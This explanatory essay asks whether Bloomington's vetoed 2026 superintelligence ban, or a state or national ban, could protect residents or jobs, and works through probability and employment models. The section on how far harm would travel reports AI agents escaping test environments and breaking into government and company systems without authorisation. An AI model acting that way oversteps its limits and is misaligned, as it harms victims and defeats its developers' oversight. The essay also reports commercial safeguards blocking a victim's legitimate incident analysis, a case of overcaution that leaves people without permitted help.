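# Can a single city or state restrict the development of superintelligence?

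## Superintelligence and the Bloomington ban

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks. The leading AI companies are working towards systems that match and then surpass people. Some prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, fear that humans could lose control of such a system and go extinct as a result.

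On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI) within the city limits. Bloomington has about 80,000 residents and the main campus of Indiana University. Fifteen days later the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would not sign the ban. By then it had drawn national attention and much mockery. Critics argued that a company would build ASI somewhere else, and that Bloomington would then be affected in the same way as the rest of the world. That argument has several premises, some of which could be true even if others are false, and its strength depends largely on what exactly the city tried to forbid.

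### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than that. The local debate has often treated the two as the same. For example, Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* uses both names for what the council voted to ban. The difference affects when a law would begin to apply, since AGI would presumably come before ASI.

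Development is the research and training that produce an AI system, before anyone outside the company uses it. In training, a company runs vast numbers of examples through the system and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Deployment is putting the finished system to use. A company may deploy a system to customers, for instance through an app, or internally, for its own work. Internal deployment can matter a great deal because the company may use the system to design its next one, and the public may not know about it.

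Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI systems of their day. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model without an account with the developer, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A city therefore could not stop people from using such a model by pressing the developer to cut off access.

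Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Lawmakers find compute attractive because a company can count it before anyone knows what the finished system will be able to do, but it is only a rough guide to those abilities. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes two bills in Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 5493 and Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10538, that would restrict systems trained on more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) until a federal review process is running. Both bills were still in committee in November 2026.

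People who expect ASI soon point to how much AI research AI systems already do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. If AI systems took over all of that work, each generation might build a better successor faster than people could follow, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Both figures are Anthropic's own claims about its product, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. There is also evidence that being able to write code is different from being able to do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended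 AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Forecasts vary widely. In July 2026, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest this expert is substantially underestimating progress. These dates are all for AGI, and how much longer ASI would take is a further guess.

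### From a withdrawn resolution to a veto

Dave Rollo, the council member behind the ban, first raised the subject with his colleagues in 2023, in a nonbinding measure. Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution on the Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would have urged the federal government to halt AGI development until someone could guarantee its "alignment with human values and well-being". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The draft also urged international agreements, so that the same rules would apply everywhere. Its one practical instruction was for the city clerk to send copies to politicians in Indianapolis and Washington.

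Rollo withdrew even that resolution after an hour's discussion, when he could see that he probably lacked a majority on the council. According to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn after Indiana University weighs in*, about six hours before the meeting the council's attorney passed on the university's objection that the resolution might affect its funding for technology research in unspecified ways. A vice provost attended but did not speak. The president of the local economic development corporation asked the council to work with the university's AI researchers instead of calling for a moratorium, and a former mayor told Rollo by email that he doubted the resolution sent a good message. Nobody on the council argued that worries about AI were foolish, but council member Steve Volan did not expect the resolution to move the state to act when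 its flagship university opposed it.

Three years later, on 10 June 2026, the Bloomington Common Council voted 9–0 to pass Rollo's *Resolution 2026-10 on the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This time Rollo had approached the university's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering, as he explained in Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*. Isak Asare, the council's president, signed the resolution. In 2023 he was a candidate for the council and co-director of a cybersecurity programme at the university.

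Rollo kept much of the 2023 wording but changed the emphasis. He replaced the recitals about lost jobs and misinformation with passages on recursive self-improvement, tests in which AI models had schemed and deceived, and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The condition for lifting the proposed federal moratorium also changed, from guaranteed alignment to a guarantee that AGI would not present "an extinction risk for humanity". Rollo kept the withdrawn draft's request that the federal government seek international agreements, and he added an appeal to other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness and developing "shared democratic safeguards".

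So in June the council itself looked to Congress and other countries for a remedy. Anyone who objects that only national or international action could contain ASI is repeating a position the council adopted without dissent less than five months before it voted for the ban. The resolution committed the city to little. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes it as directing city officials to analyse the risks, but the text contains no such order. It urges officials at every level to understand the technology, and the only city employee it assigns a task is again the clerk, who handles the copies.

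Ordinance 2026-29, by contrast, was a prohibition with penalties. Rollo introduced it in October, and the council amended it and voted 7–0 for it on 4 November, with Sydney Zulich and Kate Rosenbarger absent. The clerk delivered it to Thomson on 9 November. Indiana law gives a mayor ten days to approve or veto an ordinance and treats it as vetoed if the mayor does neither.

Thomson announced on the afternoon of the last day that she would not sign the ordinance "as written". WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) carries her full statement. She wrote that the risks of increasingly autonomous AI "deserve serious consideration", but she doubted the city's authority to regulate the technology, feared that enforcement would mean watching people's private digital activity, and did not want to discourage researchers and investors.

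Her refusal meant that the ban had never been in force. Peter Jensen, president of the Safe AI Forever Institute, a campaign group, had announced on 6 November that Bloomington had passed the first law to ban superintelligence. The ordinance had not yet reached the mayor then.

The council can override a veto with six of its nine votes. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, gave the regular meeting of 2 December as the next opportunity. Seven members had backed the ordinance, so on paper they could lose one vote and still override the veto without either absentee. The council's failure in July to override Thomson's veto of a yearly closure of Kirkwood Avenue to cars is a poor guide, because that ordinance had passed by only 5–4 and so had never had six supporters. Indiana Public Media's *City council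 fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026) records the override vote as 4–4. It is unclear whether the council attempted to override the ASI veto on 2 December, as no report of such a vote has surfaced. Rollo seemed to prefer negotiating with the mayor, and told Askins on the day of the veto that he was optimistic about working with her on a version she might eventually sign.

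### What the ordinance would have forbidden

The ordinance defines superintelligence as technology that can improve itself autonomously and is capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence, as quoted in Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*. Read literally, this is narrower than the usual meaning of ASI, because it excludes a system that surpasses every human expert but cannot modify itself. Rollo stressed this narrowness when he defended the ordinance at the council's meeting of 18 November, saying that the ban had nothing to do with the AI that local businesses and the university use. Others think the definition is too vague to apply, and Rollo has conceded that the city could not enforce the ordinance at present because experts disagree about where the threshold lies.

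The ban covers distribution and deployment, but not development. As Jensen quoted the clause, nobody may distribute a superintelligence, or permit its distribution or deployment, "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City", for any purpose. On that wording, a company could train an ASI inside Bloomington without breaking the rule until it deployed the system there or distributed it to someone in the city. Yet the fear behind the ordinance concerns development. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that superintelligence would appear once AI did essentially all of the training of new AI, and that this was the threshold "we have to avoid". A developer would cross that threshold in its own data centres, before any customer in Bloomington had the product.

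But the clause might apply broadly to companies that want to serve customers. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on a conservative site, interprets it as covering a company that keeps all its servers outside Indiana but lets someone in Bloomington use its app. That is a plausible reading of "deployed", though no court has considered it.

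The city could fine a continuing violation up to $2,500 a day, or $912,500 over a full year, and could also refer a case to the Monroe County prosecutor. It would not have to do either. In a memo to his colleagues, Rollo noted that the ordinance gives the city "complete enforcement discretion", so the ban need not cost the city anything. He also said that $2,500 a day would not matter to OpenAI. He put more weight on the possibility that a local ban would give individuals grounds to seek an injunction, a court order to stop, against an AI company that harmed them.

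The council softened the text before the final vote. According to Indiana Public Media, it removed possible fines for people who merely use a superintelligent system, leaving developers and deployers as the targets, and dropped a requirement that 95 percent of eligible voters agree to any repeal of the ban.

Accounts of the repeal rule conflict. RedState, writing five days after the vote, describes it as part of what the council passed. In its account, scientists would first have to agree that the technology was safe to 99.9999 percent certainty, and then more than 95 percent of registered voters would have to vote for repeal, so not voting would in effect count as a no. Indiana Public Media states outright that the council amended the ordinance to remove the rule, and quotes Rollo on the other change, the removal of fines for users. The enacted text would settle the matter, but on the reporting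 alone, Indiana Public Media's version is more credible. Askins independently confirms that the council adopted several amendments before it voted, and RedState doesn't mention any, so its column was probably based on an earlier draft. Indiana Public Media doesn't cover the 99.9999 percent condition, so it is unclear whether that condition survived.

The council intended the ban to be temporary, lasting only while state and federal law did not address ASI. According to RedState, it could expire if Indiana passed a qualifying law.

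Other local restrictions on the AI industry are common, but they apply to buildings. Landes, using a count cited by Tom's Hardware, reports that roughly 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A town that rejects a data centre is deciding how to use its own land and power, and it achieves its aim even if the company builds in the next county. Bloomington's council was trying to restrict the AI system itself, so development in the next county could defeat its purpose.

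### What it means to "meaningfully restrict" ASI

People who argue about whether a local ban could work often have different kinds of success in mind, such as protection, delay or influence.

A local law protects residents if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it, whatever happens elsewhere. A city's ban on smoking in restaurants does this because the smoke that harms diners comes from the same room. Whether a ban on ASI would protect residents depends on how much of the harm would come from systems used inside the city, which an ordinance can at least in principle reach, and how much would come from outside. Because different harms have different causes, a law might be useless against a catastrophe that kills people everywhere but offer some protection against the loss of a job at a Bloomington office.

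Delay means that the law causes ASI to arrive later worldwide, or never. This is a much more demanding standard, but it comes in degrees. A law that held up a single developer by six months would achieve some delay, which people who think safety research needs more time would value. Bloomington's ordinance was poorly placed to cause delay directly, since it did not restrict development and the main frontier developers have their headquarters in California. A California law might cause delay, so a verdict on Bloomington does not settle the question for every city and state.

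Influence means that the law moves other governments to act. Rollo rests most of his case on the hope that hundreds of cities will pass similar bans until legislators at higher levels have to respond. This influence is valuable only if some government eventually passes a law that does protect people or delay ASI. If a hundred towns copied an ordinance that none of them could enforce, and nothing further happened, nobody would be safer. Ridicule of the first city could also discourage others from passing bans.

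Once protection and influence are separated, the dispute in Bloomington looks less like a disagreement about facts. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told Indiana Public Media that the ordinance was well intentioned but "likely to accomplish virtually nothing". He was thinking of what the city could identify and control, and he suggested that it write rules for its own road cameras and technology purchases, which is advice about protection. Rollo largely grants the point when he says that enforcement was never the aim. But he also says that he wrote the ordinance out of concern for public safety in the community, and a resident could fairly take that as a promise of protection that the ordinance could not keep.

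Thomson objected on different grounds. She wrote that passing a law "carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle", meaning that a city should be able to implement and enforce what it adopts. If she is right, the hope of influence cannot justify an ordinance that the city cannot implement or enforce, and the proper way to seek influence is a resolution, which the council had already passed in June. Rollo would have to reply that a prohibition attracts attention that an appeal to Congress does not. The November vote did attract attention, but much of the response was mockery, and the attention does not show that any other government became more likely to act.

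## The argument that a local ban protects no one

Any influence on other governments would take time. A resident who hears that the city has banned ASI may want to know something simpler, which is whether the ban makes ASI less likely to kill them. Many critics think it does not. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If an ASI failed badly enough to kill large numbers of people, the harm would not stay where the system was built or used.
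2. A local law binds only the people and companies within its reach.
3. Developers beyond that reach will go on building.
4. So residents of the place with the ban are no safer than they would be without it.

Critics of the Bloomington ordinance tend to make only part of this argument. RedState focuses on the city's limited reach. It argues that a police officer who saw the app open on a business computer could not tell whether the software behind it broke the ordinance, and that the council never explained how the city would test, or even obtain, software that a company runs from another state. *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026), published two months before the Bloomington vote and directed at Congress, argues that China and other adversaries are unlikely to obey a ban, so an American one would only hold back American companies while firms such as China's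 DeepSeek carried on. healthranger states the conclusion most bluntly in *Bloomington's AI Ban Is a War on the Future*, a polemical blog post which claims that cities that ban AI while China builds it "are not protecting their residents".

Fred Cate's view that the ordinance would achieve "virtually nothing" is only partly an example of this argument. His main complaint to Indiana Public Media was that the ban is vague. He compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", and asked how anyone would know which drugs those were. A vague definition would undermine a worldwide ban just as badly, and a council could in principle fix it by redrafting. The numbered argument would hold even with a perfect definition, because an ASI built in California or China could still kill everyone in Bloomington.

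Supporters of the ban already accept much of this. Rollo calls ASI an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and a danger of that size would reach Bloomington wherever it started. *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Bloomington Common Council's June resolution, predicts in a recital that private companies in a competitive market "will endeavor to create the most advanced versions" of AI. This prediction is close to the premise that others will go on building ASI.

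### How far the harm would travel

A town's fire code protects the town because fire spreads to what is nearby, but an ASI that turned against people, or that somebody used against them, could do harm from much farther away. Hospitals, banks and water utilities depend on computers, many of which an intruder can reach over the internet from any country. An attacker could also use the system remotely from another continent, without having a copy of it. If someone stole the system's weights, or the developer published them, shutting down the original would achieve little.

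If an ASI designed a pathogen, or helped a person design one, ordinary travel would spread it, whether or not the places it reached had any computers. Indiana confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 6 March 2020, less than ten weeks after officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases.

All of this is conjecture about superintelligence. But in 2026 AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, entered organisations far from the companies that made them.

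Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, had assigned the agent to research medical spending. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal held only aggregate figures on health care, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The injured party was the Australian government, because the agent had read its non-public files. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

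Marles also said that activity on three other Australian sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared entirely normal. Documents released in November make that harder to accept. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline in which the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before turning to the Medicare portal.

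The timeline also shows how long a government can go without learning of a breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI notified the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It sent the notice by email to a public inbox, which staff did not check until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

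The other, better-known case occurred in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York-based company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials for its services. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. It did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents also downloaded source code. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. MeriTalk also lists disclosures by two other Californian companies.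 Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

None of these systems was an ASI, and nobody died. The incidents are weak evidence about whether an ASI would be lethal, but good evidence that distance gives little protection from an AI agent with internet access. They also suggest that the law where the harm occurs is a poor defence. Australia already had a national signals agency, which later helped investigate, and criminal laws against breaking into computers. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. He may be right, but enforcement begins after the intrusion and works by deterring people who fear punishment, whereas OpenAI said that its models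 "took actions we did not intend". A large enough fine can make a developer more careful, but a fine from Bloomington would add little to the pressure a national government can apply.

Some failures would stay local, contrary to the premise that harm would travel. If a Bloomington hospital let an ASI set drug doses and the system made a fatal error, the patients would be in Bloomington, and a citywide ban on deployment could have saved them. But this protection covers the least of the dangers that worry Rollo, and narrower rules could provide much of it. RedState points out that the city already decides who can log in to its water plant's computers and what they can install.

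Raus also suggests that a ban could make people less safe. He wants businesses to have the latest AI tools so that they can defend themselves against AI attacks. Hugging Face's experience gives him some support. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Bloomington's ordinance would not forbid such tools, since none of them is an ASI. If ASI existed elsewhere, though, a city that kept it out might have to defend its hospitals and utilities with inferior software. That would be a disadvantage only if the defenders could trust the ASI, which people who fear ASI have reason to doubt.

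### Danger before anyone releases the system

Bloomington's ordinance would not have prevented either incident, even if the AI systems involved had met its definition of superintelligence. It covers only distribution and deployment, and OpenAI had not released the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, though another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. According to Metz and Stone, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and had disabled the safeguards normally used in its commercial products. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models.

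A car doesn't endanger the public while it sits in the manufacturer's yard, so it makes sense for most safety rules to apply when it reaches the road. AI agents, however, can do harm before they have any customers. According to OpenAI, its models were trying to get out of their test environment in May and had reached the open internet by May 26. A team inside the company noticed the activity that month. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. A law triggered by distribution would not have applied at any point in those weeks.

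If an ASI under test in California broke into the computers of a Bloomington company, the city's lawyers could try to stretch the ordinance to cover the break-in by arguing that the developer had permitted a deployment "into the premises" of a local business. If a court agreed, the developer would owe a fine. But the ordinance would apply only once the system was inside the company's computers, and a system as dangerous as Rollo fears might kill everyone before the city could collect the fine.

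A ban on development would at least address the right stage. The bill that Senator Sanders introduced in September would prohibit both developing and deploying an ASI, MeriTalk reports. Adding "development" to Bloomington's ordinance would have made it more coherent but hardly more protective, because no frontier developer trains its models there.

### Dikes, smallpox and carbon

A weakest-link good is a benefit whose level depends on the participant who does least. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), imagined a low, flat island where each citizen owns a slice of land running down to the coast and decides how high to build the dike along it. In a storm, the sea floods the whole island over the lowest section, so raising any other section protects no one.

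Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the idea to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, because the disease could return to any country as long as it circulated in one. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. If Somalia had failed to stop transmission, decades of vaccination elsewhere would not have eradicated the disease.

Climate change works differently because warming depends on the total of everyone's emissions. A town that burns less coal makes the planet slightly cooler than it would otherwise have been, even if no other town does anything. Part of the benefit may be lost if the work that burned the coal moves elsewhere, but the remaining cut still helps. A town that raises its dike, by contrast, may gain nothing, so supporters of a local ASI ban cannot simply point to cities that set climate targets without waiting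 for the rest of the world.

In one respect, ASI is a harder problem than the island's. Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods because a citizen who skimps on the dike floods their own house, and so has a good reason to match the neighbours' efforts. But an AI developer expects to gain from building ASI, perhaps enormously, and may think that the danger is small or that it can manage it. Barrett uses a separate category, mutual restraint, for problems in which countries must all refrain from doing something. This category describes the incentives around ASI better than the comparison with smallpox does, because no government wanted to keep smallpox.

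The comparison with dikes also makes the case against local bans look stronger than it is. Water will certainly come over the lowest section of the island's dike, but nobody knows whether any particular developer will succeed in building ASI. Restraint in one place therefore has some value even while others continue development.

### A model of who builds it first

A little probability shows how much it is worth. Let p_i be the chance that developers in place i build an ASI in a given year. If success in one place has no bearing on success in another, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

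P(ASI somewhere) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". Each term (1 − p_i) is the chance that place i does not build an ASI. The product of these terms is the chance that no place does, and one minus that product is the chance that at least one does.

Suppose the yearly chance that someone builds ASI is 10 percent in one American state where most of the leading developers work, 4 percent in the rest of the country, 5 percent in a rival country and 1 percent everywhere else. These numbers are invented. The chance that nobody succeeds in a given year is 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.813, which leaves an 18.7 percent chance that somebody does. The table shows the effect of different bans, assuming perfect compliance. Its last column gives the average wait for the first ASI if the yearly chances never changed.

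| Who bans ASI | What happens to the barred work | Chance of ASI somewhere in a year | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 18.7% | 5.3 years |
| A city with no developer | There is none | 18.7% | 5.3 years |
| The state | All of it stops | 9.7% | 10.3 years |
| The state | 8 of the 10 points move to the rest of the country | 17.2% | 5.8 years |
| The whole country | All of it stops | 6.0% | 16.8 years |

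A city with no developer has a p_i of zero, so it contributes a factor of one to the product with or without a ban. The argument that a local ban protects no one is therefore right about the direct effect of a ban in Bloomington. If the state's ban stopped the work outright, however, the yearly chance would fall by almost half, and people in Bloomington would benefit as much as people in that state. Displacement, the share of the barred work that continues somewhere else, reduces this benefit. With 8 of the 10 points displaced, the average delay shrinks from five years to less than six months. The formula can't show whether that much of the work would move. Estimating that requires evidence about chips, electricity and staff.

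In the model, cutting the state's chance of building an ASI by one percentage point lowers the total chance by about 0.9 points, because there is a 0.9 chance that nobody else builds one that year. If the rival country were certain to succeed, the same cut would not lower the total at all, and ASI would be a pure weakest-link problem. The critics' argument therefore requires that others not only keep building but are nearly certain to succeed within the period that residents care about.

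Over a long enough period, a local ban might protect no one. If the same yearly chances held for ten years, the probability that somebody would build an ASI would be 87 percent without the state's ban and 64 percent with it, assuming the ban pushed no development elsewhere. A ban in one place is therefore much better at delaying ASI than at preventing it for good, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

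### What the assumption of independence hides

The formula treats the four places as independent, but their developers all face the same scientific problem. Current methods may be unable to produce an ASI at all, in which case every developer will fail. Suppose there is an even chance of this, and that each place's yearly chance is double the original figure if current methods can work. The chance of ASI in a single year hardly changes, at 17.5 percent. Over ten years, however, the state's ban now lowers the chance only from 49 to 44 percent, because the other places will probably build ASI within the decade anyway if current methods can produce it, and the ban is unnecessary if they can't.

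Developers also learn from one another. They read the same papers and hire one another's staff, and a laggard may steal a leader's AI system. If companies elsewhere depend heavily on the state's developers for ideas, a ban would slow them down too, and the model understates the ban's value. But a rival country might spend more because it sees the ban as a chance to take the lead, in which case the model overstates the ban's value. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

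The formula also treats every ASI as equally dangerous. The risk a place poses to people is the chance that it builds an ASI multiplied by the chance that this ASI then kills people on a large scale. Suppose the second chance is 5 percent for developers in the state and 20 percent for developers elsewhere, who take less care. Before any ban, the yearly chance of a lethal ASI is then about 2.5 percent. If the state bans ASI, and 8 percentage points of its 10 percent yearly chance of building one move to the rest of the country, where developers follow the lower local standard of care, the chance of a lethal ASI rises to about 3.6 percent, and the ban makes everyone less safe.

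This result depends on careful developers becoming careless when they move, which is doubtful if a company takes the same staff and procedures with it. It also assumes that the developers in the leading state are the careful ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and all three lost control of AI agents in 2026. But they did disclose these incidents, though OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell the Australian government. A developer that kept such incidents secret would look safer than it was.

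### Small reductions and national bans

Supporters of local bans could accept all of this and reply that when the possible loss is so large, even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth having. If a law lowered the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 lives a year in a world of 8 billion people. Rollo argues that his ordinance need not cost the city anything, so on this reasoning even a remote chance of helping might seem worth taking. However, almost all of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Bloomington's share would be 0.08 lives a year, or about one resident every twelve years.

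This reply is strong for a state with many developers. If most of the work moved elsewhere, and one ASI in ten would kill everyone wherever it was built, the state's ban would still lower the yearly chance of extinction by 0.15 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 12 million lives worldwide. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would also show that a ban can be very valuable even when most of the work moves, provided that the displaced work is no more dangerous than before.

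The reply is much weaker for Bloomington, because it depends on the ban reducing the risk at least slightly, and the city's ban has no direct effect on whether anyone builds ASI. A start-up deterred by the ban could set up in the next county. The remaining hope is that the ban influences people elsewhere, but that effect would be small and indirect, and given the ridicule that followed the vote, it could easily raise the risk. The size of the possible loss is not a reason to pass a law when nobody can tell whether the law would raise or lower the risk.

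The other reply is that if a city's ban is useless because other places will keep building, a national ban must be useless because other countries will, and so no government should ever act. Raus would presumably accept this for the United States, since he opposes a national ban on those grounds. But the argument is weaker for larger territories. In the invented example, a national ban cuts the yearly chance from 18.7 to 6.0 percent, if none of the work goes abroad. Someone can therefore dismiss Bloomington's ban and support a national one without contradicting themselves, because most of the development happens in the country and none of it in the city.

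Raus is still right that a national ban would leave some of the danger in place, but the same is true of a ban by any other government. If only the rival country banned ASI, the yearly chance would be 14.5 percent. If only the places grouped as "everywhere else" did so, it would be 17.9 percent. Even the state with most of the developers cannot get it below 9.7 percent alone. A ban by any one of the four would leave more than half of the danger in place, but if all of them refuse to act for that reason, the chance stays at 18.7 percent. Sanders's bill seems intended to address this problem. MeriTalk reports that it would direct the United States to pursue international agreements and to use measures such as export controls to keep ASI from being developed elsewhere. A city council has no comparable tools, apart from appealing to Congress, as Bloomington had already done in June.

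## Whether a local ban can protect local jobs

Rollo worries about both extinction and unemployment, according to Indiana Public Media. A local ban could do something about unemployment even if it did nothing about extinction, because a job, unlike a pathogen or a stolen copy of an AI system, has a location, and its employer has to obey the law there. But people can buy much of the work that AI does from somewhere else, and a town cannot ban the use of AI elsewhere.

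Bloomington's ordinance would not have saved any job from the AI employers use today, because none of it meets the ordinance's definition of superintelligence. The ordinance could affect employment only if someone built a superintelligence or the council extended the ban to ordinary AI. All the evidence about AI and jobs comes from today's weaker systems.

### How AI used elsewhere removes local jobs

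Work is tradable if customers can buy its product from a distance, so that local workers compete with outside suppliers. Writing software, keeping accounts, translating documents and answering customers' calls are tradable, but cutting hair is not.

Suppose a town bans AI, and an accounting firm there has 20 employees and clients all over the state. A competitor in another city starts using AI and offers the same tax return for half the price. The firm's out-of-town clients can switch immediately without anyone breaking the town's law, because both they and the competitor are outside the town.

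Some clients inside the town will also switch to the competitor, and others will replace their accountant with an online AI service. A ban worded like Bloomington's might forbid the online service, but the town would have to find out who was using it, and Thomson objected to that kind of monitoring when she vetoed the ordinance.

The owner can also move the firm. If the new office is in the next county, the employees may keep their jobs and commute, so the town loses a business but little employment. If the firm moves to another state, most of them would lose their jobs.

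Without the ban, the firm could have used AI itself. It might then have kept its clients but needed only 12 employees, or it might have cut its prices, won new clients and hired more people. So even for a single firm, it is hard to predict whether a ban would save or destroy jobs.

### Jobs within reach of a local law

A local law has the most power over work that must be done in person. A plumber has to be in the house with the leak, so a competitor in another state cannot use AI to take the job. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and its filling stations still employ attendants decades after self-service became normal elsewhere in the country. Lawmakers originally gave fire safety as the reason, and drivers presumably pay the attendants' wages through the price of petrol. But self-service in Pennsylvania has not eliminated those jobs, except perhaps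 at a few stations near the border.

Driving may be the closest equivalent for AI. A rule requiring a human driver in every truck on Colorado's roads would protect drivers there even if Texas allowed driverless trucks. In 2026 Colorado's legislature passed restrictions on automated driving systems in trucks and other commercial vehicles. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) reports that Polis vetoed them, saying they would have kept the state from "being on the cutting edge of innovation".

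Licensing lets a government protect some work that would otherwise be tradable. Software can draft a will or read an X-ray from anywhere, but a state can require a lawyer or doctor it has licensed to take responsibility for the result. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy and reserved that work for licensed professionals. Such a law stops a clinic from replacing its therapists with software, but it does less to protect their jobs if patients leave to confide in a general chatbot at home. States license most of these occupations, so a city council can make little use of this method.

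A government can also keep its own employees instead of replacing them with AI. Residents cannot get a parking permit from another city, so a city that keeps its clerks won't lose customers to a competitor. Its taxpayers do lose whatever money the software would have saved. A council can make that choice in its budget, without banning anything. Bloomington's largest employer, however, is Indiana University, a state institution that makes its own decisions about AI and encourages its students and faculty to use ChatGPT.

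### An invented town

In an example with invented numbers, a town has 10,000 jobs that AI could affect, 4,000 of them tradable and 6,000 not. AI used elsewhere will eliminate 30 percent of the tradable jobs, or 1,200, whatever the town does. If local employers adopt AI, they will eliminate 20 percent of the non-tradable jobs, also 1,200. A local ban that everyone obeyed would therefore save at most 1,200 of the 2,400 jobs the town would otherwise lose.

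It would save fewer if local firms lost business because they could not use AI. Let x be the extra share of tradable jobs that disappears for this reason. Then

net jobs saved = 0.20 × 6,000 − x × 4,000

| | Tradable jobs lost | Other jobs lost | Net jobs saved by the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 1,200 | 1,200 | – |
| Ban, and local firms lose no extra business (x = 0) | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
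| Ban, x = 10% | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| Ban, x = 30% | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban, x = 40% | 2,800 | 0 | −400 |

When x reaches 30 percent, the ban has doubled the losses in tradable work and no longer saves jobs overall. The result also depends heavily on the mix of work. If 8,000 of the jobs were tradable and 2,000 were not, the town would lose 2,800 jobs without a ban, and a ban could save at most 400 of them.

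The example leaves out some costs. People who lose tradable jobs spend less in local restaurants and shops, which then need fewer staff. Saving jobs through the ban also means higher prices or slower service for residents.

With an ASI, the percentages would probably be much higher. It could remove most tradable jobs rather than 30 percent, and if it also designed capable robots, plumbers would be at risk too. A local ban might then protect many on-the-spot jobs, but the town would have lost most of the outside income that used to pay for them.

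### The China shock

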